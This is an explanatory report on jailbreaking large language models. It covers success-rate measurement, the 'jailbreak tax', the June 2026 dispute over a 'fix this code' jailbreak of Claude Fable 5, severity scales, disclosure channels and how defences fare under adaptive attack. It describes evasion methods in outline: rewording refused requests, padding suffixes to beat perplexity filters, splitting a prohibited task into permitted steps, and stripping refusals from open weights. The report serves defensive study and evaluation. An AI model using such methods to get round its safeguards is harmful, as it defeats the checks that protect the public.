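They then tested how well an attacker could do without a jailbreak. They took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks and put each one to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with the randomness turned up. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88% with about as many tries, and most of the others below 60%. The five-point difference means little because the two studies used different judges. Still, a new jailbreak that gets many tries should at least beat plain repetition.

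Some of those 160 requests were also barely harmful. The original study tried each request once, without a jailbreak, and recorded success rates of 31% to 52%, depending on the model. Its "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps and one about how adult websites charge their subscribers. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten political requests. They considered seven borderline and two clearly allowed. The benchmark counts each answer to such questions as a successful attack, even though a model that answers them has not failed.

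A low success rate can also mislead, because a model that refused everything would score zero. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead ranks models by how much it costs to break them.

A tester who only wants to know whether a model can fail at all doesn't need to measure a success rate, because one confirmed harmful answer shows that it can.

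### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model can comply fully and still give a wrong answer. Nikolić and colleagues call the loss of accuracy the "jailbreak tax". They measured it on questions whose answers anyone can check. First, they gave a model mathematics or biology questions and recorded its accuracy. Then they made it refuse those questions, either with an instruction in the system prompt or with extra training. Finally, they used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals and marked the answers that came out. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappeared:

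$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions that the model answered, so a refusal does not add to the tax.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. PAIR removed up to 91% of that accuracy (its "tax"), leaving about 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced accuracy little but often failed to get past the model's refusals. Across the attacks, success rate had no clear relationship to the tax. The tax was no lower on a model with 405 billion parameters, and it was not consistently higher on harder problems.

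A simple counter-instruction in the system prompt restored the answers at full accuracy, so the model still had the knowledge, and the refusal training did not cause the loss in accuracy. The attacks that changed the request most tended to do the most damage, and some of the rewriting may have removed facts the model needed.

Artificial refusals might behave differently from real ones, so the researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training. They had GPT-4o reword mathematics problems to sound criminal, without changing the calculations. As a control, they made a second version about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that Claude could solve in that form. PAIR and TAP got past the refusals more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%. This test is more realistic, and the drop is far smaller than the 91% found with artificial refusals.

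Earlier results were mixed. StrongREJECT also found that jailbreak wording lowered scores on a knowledge test, while AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, found little loss but tested only one jailbreak. Mathematics problems have a single right answer, whereas harmful instructions might still be useful with a few errors, or a single error might make them useless.

The tax limits a novice more than an expert, because a novice may act on a wrong answer that an expert could recognise and discard before trying again. An attacker can also choose a method with a low tax, so a high average across methods is little protection.

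### "Fix this code"

In June 2026, a disagreement about one jailbreak took a leading model offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June: Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted partners doing defensive cybersecurity work, and Claude Fable 5, for the public, with much stronger safeguards that included classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours before the release looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one.

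On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials about a report by its own researchers. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies called the administration that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

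The most detailed public description of Amazon's experiment comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who built Microsoft's first programme for rewarding people who report flaws. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the fixes work.

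Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. That code may be one of Moussouris's test scripts, since a script can check a fix by trying to trigger the original flaw.

### What each side claimed

People familiar with the matter told Axios that Amazon's researchers had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a threat to national security. Amazon did not argue its case in public. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions.

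The government described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and would have avoided the controls if it had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the report as isolated. An official said that no other company's models reached the standard set by Mythos, so the administration did not regard them as national security threats.

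Anthropic at first called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" supported only by verbal evidence. After studying the report, it tested weaker models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had produced routine defensive work and nothing unique to Mythos.

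Moussouris went further and denied that this was a bypass. Defenders need a model that can fix a file, explain why the fix matters and test it, and she argued that no developer could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Her point is hard to dispute, because anyone, including an attacker, can find the flaws by comparing the corrected file with the original. She also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

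Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that these particular outputs gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the technique could produce. Known and deliberately planted flaws are probably easier to find than undiscovered ones in well-tested software, so weaker models' success on them doesn't show what Fable 5 would have found if someone had asked it to "fix" harder code. The government's concern was closer to that question, which the published accounts don't settle. Anthropic also had a stake in the result and chose the outside expert who read the report.

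### The new classifier and its cost

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In August, the White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

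Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The 99% applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence about other wordings. Anthropic also acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, and the extra false alarms partly support her warning.

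Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique got the model to answer requests within this margin, but not the dangerous requests the margin is meant to guard against. Such a jailbreak succeeds in that the model did something its safeguards were meant to prevent, but it may cause no harm.

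However, Anthropic later published a list of what the classifiers are meant to block, which complicates the case slightly. Anthropic puts finding flaws that other models can find in the low-risk category, part of which falls in the safety margin, and developing exploits in the high-risk category, which it intends to block. Read literally, the high-risk category includes the single exploit demonstration, no matter how easily weaker models could produce it.

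### A scale for severity

Anthropic published that list together with a draft scale for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The grade depends on four scores:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Unreliable output lowers the score if only an expert could pick out the useful parts, so a high jailbreak tax would count here.
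- *Breadth* is how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public method gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work and remains confidential gets zero.

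If the capability gain is zero, the grade is CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. Being able to raise it matters because adding scores can undervalue a rare but devastating technique. For example, a narrow, difficult and secret jailbreak could reveal a critical flaw in software that millions of people use, yet get few points on three of the four axes.

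*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the attacker gains? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How many people could get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
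| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
| Does it survive long conversations and agent tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is a useful addition, because a jailbreak that works for only one reply may be of little help in an attack that takes hundreds of steps. CNAS also intends its axes for any dangerous subject, including biology and chemistry, while CJS covers only cybersecurity. The two differ most in who would do the grading. CNAS wants government agencies to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and match their response to the risk. Anthropic's draft is mainly a tool for developers, though the company hopes governments will use the same terms.

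People who use the term "universal jailbreak" may disagree about what counts as one. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in its documentation for Fable 5 that UK AISI had built a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for the model. Both statements can be true only if the UK AISI jailbreak was too narrow to count as universal, and readers need a definition of "universal" to know how narrow that is.

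A different score, from the bug-bounty platform 0DIN, can rank the same jailbreak quite differently. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 40% of the score depends on the share of tested companies and models that a technique affects. The rest depends on how flexibly it works across subjects and how dangerous its results are. Suppose a technique works on only one of five companies' models and one of ten models overall. Out of a possible 4 points for reach, it gets

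$$10 \times (0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.15 \times 0.1) = 0.65.$$

An attack that works on only one model could still get a high CJS grade if that model is by far the most capable, because the model may offer something no other tool can.

### The same behaviour, a different grade

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero and the grade would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it.

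By the same reasoning, Amazon's technique would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison is right and the technique unlocks nothing more. Its wording was short and easy to repeat, but ease and discoverability don't affect the rating when the capability gain is zero.

Measuring jailbreaks against existing tools makes sense for deciding which to fix first. But a grade needs a date, because it can fall without anyone fixing anything. If one company released a powerful model with no safeguards, jailbreaks that brought out the same abilities in other companies' models would drop to CJS-0, even though attackers would be better off. The scale measures how much one jailbreak adds to the danger, so a low grade can mean either that the ability is harmless or that everyone already has it.

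The scale is still changing. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that this rating grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four.

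### Where to report a jailbreak

A severity scale is useful only if the people who find jailbreaks can report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that they often can't. As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They then needed permission to discuss their findings, and it was unclear whether they could warn another company whose model had the same weakness.

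Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak that had produced detailed instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google considers a disclosure programme the wrong tool for such problems because they need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

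They also object to developers grading the jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished rules, since a company that advertises how well its model resisted testing has a reason to rate a jailbreak as less serious than it is. They too have an interest in how jailbreaks are graded, because Barton-Cooper looks for them and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which developers hire to test models. But the Fable 5 dispute supports their point, because the main evidence that the jailbreak was minor came from the company whose model was offline.

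After the dispute, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Reporters can tell other affected companies and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. They aren't paid, and the channel doesn't cover jailbreaks related to biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this difference in treatment to outside pressure rather than risk, since a jailbreak that helps someone build such a weapon is at least as dangerous as one that helps a hacker.

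Publishing a jailbreak prompt before the developer has fixed the problem could help an attacker immediately, because the prompt works for whoever reads it. Traditional software security handles this risk with a temporary embargo, typically of a few months, after which the finder may publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same for jailbreaks, with an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, alert every affected company and the government at once, and later publish how long the fixes took. Full prompts and harmful outputs would stay confidential even after the embargo, so outsiders would learn that a weakness existed without getting a working attack.

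CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software flaws, has done similar work since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process, though developers are free to ignore the reports.

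## How well do defences hold against attackers who adapt?

A developer who learns of a jailbreak can usually block that exact wording, but the attacker can then try a different one. An adaptive attacker designs the attack against a specific defence and revises it after each failure. A defence that stops every known attack may therefore do little against someone who studies it.

### Training the model

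Adversarial training adds jailbreaks, each paired with a refusal, to the examples in refusal training. The developer also includes harmless requests so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

With a fixed collection of attacks, the model may learn only to recognise that collection, as Claude v1.3 apparently did with role-play. Developers can instead generate new attacks on the current version of the model throughout training. The goal is then

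$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \Big[ \max_{a \in A} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, a) \Big],$$

where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ a harmful request, $a$ an attack from the permitted set $A$, and $\mathcal{L}$ a number that grows as a harmful answer becomes more likely. The inner step looks for the worst attack on the present model, and the outer step adjusts the model to resist it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out that in research on image models, only adversarial training gave meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack included in the training. This training is harder with text because attacks take more computation to find. Projected gradient descent finds a strong pixel attack in a modest number of steps, while finding a single GCG suffix can require testing 256,000 candidates. OpenAI therefore uses an automated attacker,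 GPT-Red, to generate attacks for training.

Circuit-breaker training moves the network's internal vectors for harmful text away from their old values and keeps those for harmless text unchanged, so that a harmful answer breaks down as the model writes it. In principle, this should work however the attacker words the request.

A developer can also train a probe on the model's internal vectors without changing the model. For a vector $h$, the probe computes $w \cdot h + b$, with $w$ and $b$ learned from examples, and flags the conversation if the result is above a threshold. This takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed $h$.

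### Filtering and voting

A filter for improbable text uses a small language model to compute the perplexity of a prompt with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big)$$

If each token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A suffix of 20 strange tokens, each with a probability of 1/5,000, has a perplexity of 5,000, and the filter blocks it easily. But perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, so adding 180 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1/20, lowers it to about 35. GhostPrompt recovered much of its success rate by adding ordinary text like this. Checking short stretches of text separately would catch the suffix, but it would also block more computer code and misspelt messages. Neither kind of filter stops a fluent role-play.

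Voting exploits the fragility of computed strings. The program makes several copies of the prompt, changes a few random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and refuses if most of the copies get a refusal. If an attack still works on an altered copy with probability $s$, independently of the others, it wins a vote among five copies with probability

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} s^i (1-s)^{5-i}.$$

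One defence runs the model on five copies of a prompt, each with a few letters changed, and takes a majority vote. Suppose an attack succeeds on each copy independently with probability $s$. For a fragile string with $s = 0.2$, the vote lowers the attacker's chance of success to about 6%. A poem or a story keeps its meaning when a few letters change, and if $s = 0.8$, the vote raises the attacker's chance to 94%. Voting also takes five runs of the model per prompt, and the altered letters can make its answers to harmless questions worse.

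### Classifiers around the model

Developers of the best-defended models rely heavily on safeguard classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers built from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons. A language model turns the rules into many example conversations, which Anthropic uses to train one classifier on requests and another on answers.

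A prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, but it also refused many harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first full version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In a public bounty programme, contestants found one universal jailbreak.

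Further tests revealed a weakness in checking requests and answers separately. Suppose a user gets the cinema chatbot to call the masked thief "the pudding". The answer then reads like a recipe, and nothing in it would lead a classifier that checks only answers to block it. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the whole exchange, which cut successful attacks by more than half but increased the computation needed by 50%.

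To reduce compute, a probe now screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive check. If that check adds 50% to the compute for an exchange and receives 2% of the traffic, average compute rises by 1%, which is roughly what Anthropic reports. The probe can wrongly flag some harmless requests because it only sends them for a closer look.

Anthropic reported in January 2026 that 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts had turned up one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as universal only if it got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. An attack that got such answers to only six questions would not have counted, though it might still have been useful to an attacker.

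Some of the remaining attacks also made the model less capable. On a difficult science test, they lowered its accuracy from 74% to as low as 32%, a relative drop (or "jailbreak tax") of 57%. Others reduced accuracy much less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

### What changes with images

For models that accept pictures, a developer can adversarially train the image encoder on perturbed pictures, using projected gradient descent to compute the perturbations. A program can also resize or blur each picture slightly to disrupt any pattern an attacker has computed, which is the same idea as voting. This second defence would probably fail against Cui and colleagues' picture, because they shifted, rotated and resized it throughout their search.

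Neither method helps when the picture is ordinary and the harm comes from combining it with the question. A classifier then has to assess the picture and the question together, as with the two film posters. Checking the answer is simpler, because the answer is text whether the request was text or an image.

There is little public evidence on how well the newest models resist such attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a short test of prohibited requests that combine text and images, on which GPT-6 Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's description doesn't mention computed pixel changes, so the result provides little evidence of how well the model resists them.

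### Do layers multiply?

Developers often combine several of these defences. If three layers each let through 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, the share that passes all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. But suppose all three miss the same 10%, perhaps because their training examples had the same gap. Each layer still lets through 10% when tested alone, and all three together also let through 10%, a hundred times as many as the multiplication predicts.

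An adaptive attacker looks for gaps that the defences share. If three independent layers each let through one random attack in ten, an attacker submitting random attacks needs 1,000 attempts on average to get past all three. An attacker who can see which layer blocked an attempt, and can fix one problem without undoing the last fix, needs only about 10 attempts per layer, or 30 in total. A service can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the attempt.

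Defence layers that work differently are less likely to miss the same attacks. Anthropic found that its probe and its external classifier catch different attacks, which is a good reason to use both. But that comparison covers only attacks that someone had already thought of. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks still worked against several filters combined.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

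Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They argue that those rates came from weak tests, in which researchers reused old attack prompts or ran a standard method such as GCG without adjusting it. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work: gradient search, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, or human attackers.

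The defences fell into four families:

- *Prompting*: Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an optimised protective instruction.
- *Training*: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign.
- *Detectors*: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor, which are separate classifiers.
- *Secrets*: Data Sentinel and MELON, which depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know.

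The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of tasks for assistants with tools, reportedly succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 2% of cases, but the search succeeded in 96%. The trained attacker succeeded in every case tested against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and in 98% against RPO. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading a document, and its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The trained attacker evaded it every time and made the model do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy.

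The table shows the defences that the researchers added to existing models for AgentDojo. "Fixed" is the benchmark's standard attack, and the last column is the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
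| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack on Gemini but failed most of the time against the search. When the search succeeded on Gemini, it typically took 13 to 46 of the 800 queries allowed.

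GPT-5 Mini is a partial exception. Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on it by 28 points, and PIGuard cut it by 26. The researchers think a larger attack budget would overcome these defences, but they did not test this. The detector results also somewhat overstate how well an attacker would do in practice, because the search received each detector's confidence score, which a real service would probably not reveal.

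Over 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares many people with a single run of a program. The best participant who tried all 29 had a success rate of 75%.

Contestants did not always find the defended models harder to attack. Their success rate per attempt on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 43.7% with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it, probably because different people were trying. MELON, however, cut the rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on from 11.1% to 0.4%. This result comes from one scenario, but it suggests that a breakable defence can still make an attacker work much harder.

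Nasr and colleagues left out designs that fix an assistant's actions before it reads untrusted text, because most of their attacks would automatically fail against such designs. They also set out to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how much work that would take. The amount of work matters a great deal to a developer whose model is already in public use.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures how long experts take to find a jailbreak. In two tests of leading systems released six months apart, the institute's staff looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes in the first test and over seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long.

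The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement in one respect. The expert in the second test had to develop a new attack, whereas the expert in the first found and applied a publicly known one, and the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else had spent inventing it. But the institute's methods also improve, as Davies (2025) notes in *State of Jailbreaks*, so seven hours in the later test may indicate stronger defences than seven hours would have earlier.

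The gains are also uneven. Davies, who works at the institute, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. More capable models were only slightly more robust, with capability explaining about a tenth of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). Davies credits the progress to companies' investment in safeguards.

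The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In 2026, it needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. CNAS notes that automated black-box attacks on classifiers also advanced that year.

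### The price of a jailbreak

In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compared companies' models by the estimated cost, in dollars, of finding a universal attack with an automated program. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, built the program to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under identical conditions.

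| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated above $14,000 |

The highest cost, $14,000, is more than 200 times the lowest, $58. FAR.AI considers the weaker models fixable because every weakness it found involves a type of attack that other companies already defend against. But the lowest cost matters more to an attacker who needs only one capable model.

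FAR.AI cautions that it tested a representative set of attacks and deliberately held some back. It says its dollar figures measure difficulty for someone using its program, not a market price, and are based on little effort from the attacker. An expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows why that last limit matters. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a post from a security company, reports, citing OpenAI's documentation, that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those attacks before release, so they don't contradict the leaderboard's $14,000 figure. But an expert who needed six hours would have to charge over $2,300 an hour to cost that much. The figure is therefore best read as the price of recombining known tricks,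 and a skilled person may find a new one for less.

### The newest system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the same arrangement of a probe followed by a classifier, here trained to block hacking. The testing company Trajectory Labs made about 6,500 requests over about 74 hours without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Another company, 10a Labs, got nothing it could turn into a weapon from over 6,700 prompts. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to two of 200 questions, both on subjects with legitimate as well as harmful uses.

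Trajectory Labs did find a gap that better classifiers may not close. In ten sessions, its testers split a prohibited task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, without revealing the overall goal. Four sessions produced a working exploit, each time with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps. A user of the cinema chatbot could similarly ask innocent questions about costumes and scenes, then have another program guess the ending from the answers. No single exchange breaks a rule, so a classifier that judges each one correctly still doesn't stop the attack. In these tests, the attack took a lot of manual work and produced nothing reusable.

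OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published two days later, addresses part of Nasr and colleagues' criticism. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, and another test used attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. Astra did better than earlier models on both. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests cover the model without its classifiers, so they measure only one layer of defence. OpenAI built the fixed prompts to defeat earlier models, which biases that comparison in Astra's favour.

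The prompt-injection results suggest that some of the improvement is specific to the attacker used in training. On OpenAI's internal test, which uses GPT-Red, the success rate of indirect attacks fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's set of 1,810 attacks, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate per attempt fell about 3.5-fold, from about 2.1% to 0.6%. The two sets of attacks differ in other ways, but the outside test is probably the better guide to how well the defences would hold against a new attacker.

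### The price for everyone else

A classifier gives each exchange a score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also increases over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. A better classifier can stop more attacks while blocking fewer harmless requests. The second version of Anthropic's classifier refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic, an 87% reduction from the first.

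Even that rate affects many people. A service that receives 10 million harmless requests would block about 5,000 of them.

Safeguards against hacking block more legitimate work than those against biological weapons, because ordinary programmers do much of the same work as attackers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early figure from Anthropic that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered a switch to the weaker fallback model. The classifier that Anthropic added after the June dispute made false alarms more common. Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive work than Fable 5, but still more than Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills.

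Published over-refusal rates can leave out false alarms caused by classifiers. Anthropic's main table gives Fable 5.1 an over-refusal rate of 0% without a system prompt, but the company ran that test without the production classifiers, which cause the false alarms that programmers complain about. Even without the classifiers, adding the system prompt from Anthropic's chat service raised the share of harmful requests handled safely from 94.7% to 99.5%, but also raised over-refusal from 0% to 0.34%.

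For an assistant with tools, a false alarm can stop a whole task. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the Protect AI detector nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

### Models that anyone can download

Outside filters work only while the developer runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters, and can also remove its trained refusals with little compute, for example by deleting the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. The developer can't monitor these users or close their accounts. It also can't recall the copies people have, so it can't fix jailbreaks in them.

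The protection therefore has to be in the parameters and survive an attacker who can change them. The UK AI Security Institute mentions early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can prevent a model from learning a dangerous skill while still letting it learn useful ones. How precisely this works in practice is still unclear, and an attacker might supply some of the missing knowledge in the prompt.

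Open models also limit what the safeguards on closed ones can achieve. The institute's report put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so an ability that a company restricts today may be freely available within a year. Strong safeguards can still delay misuse, which gives defenders with access to the closed model time to look for software flaws and fix them first.
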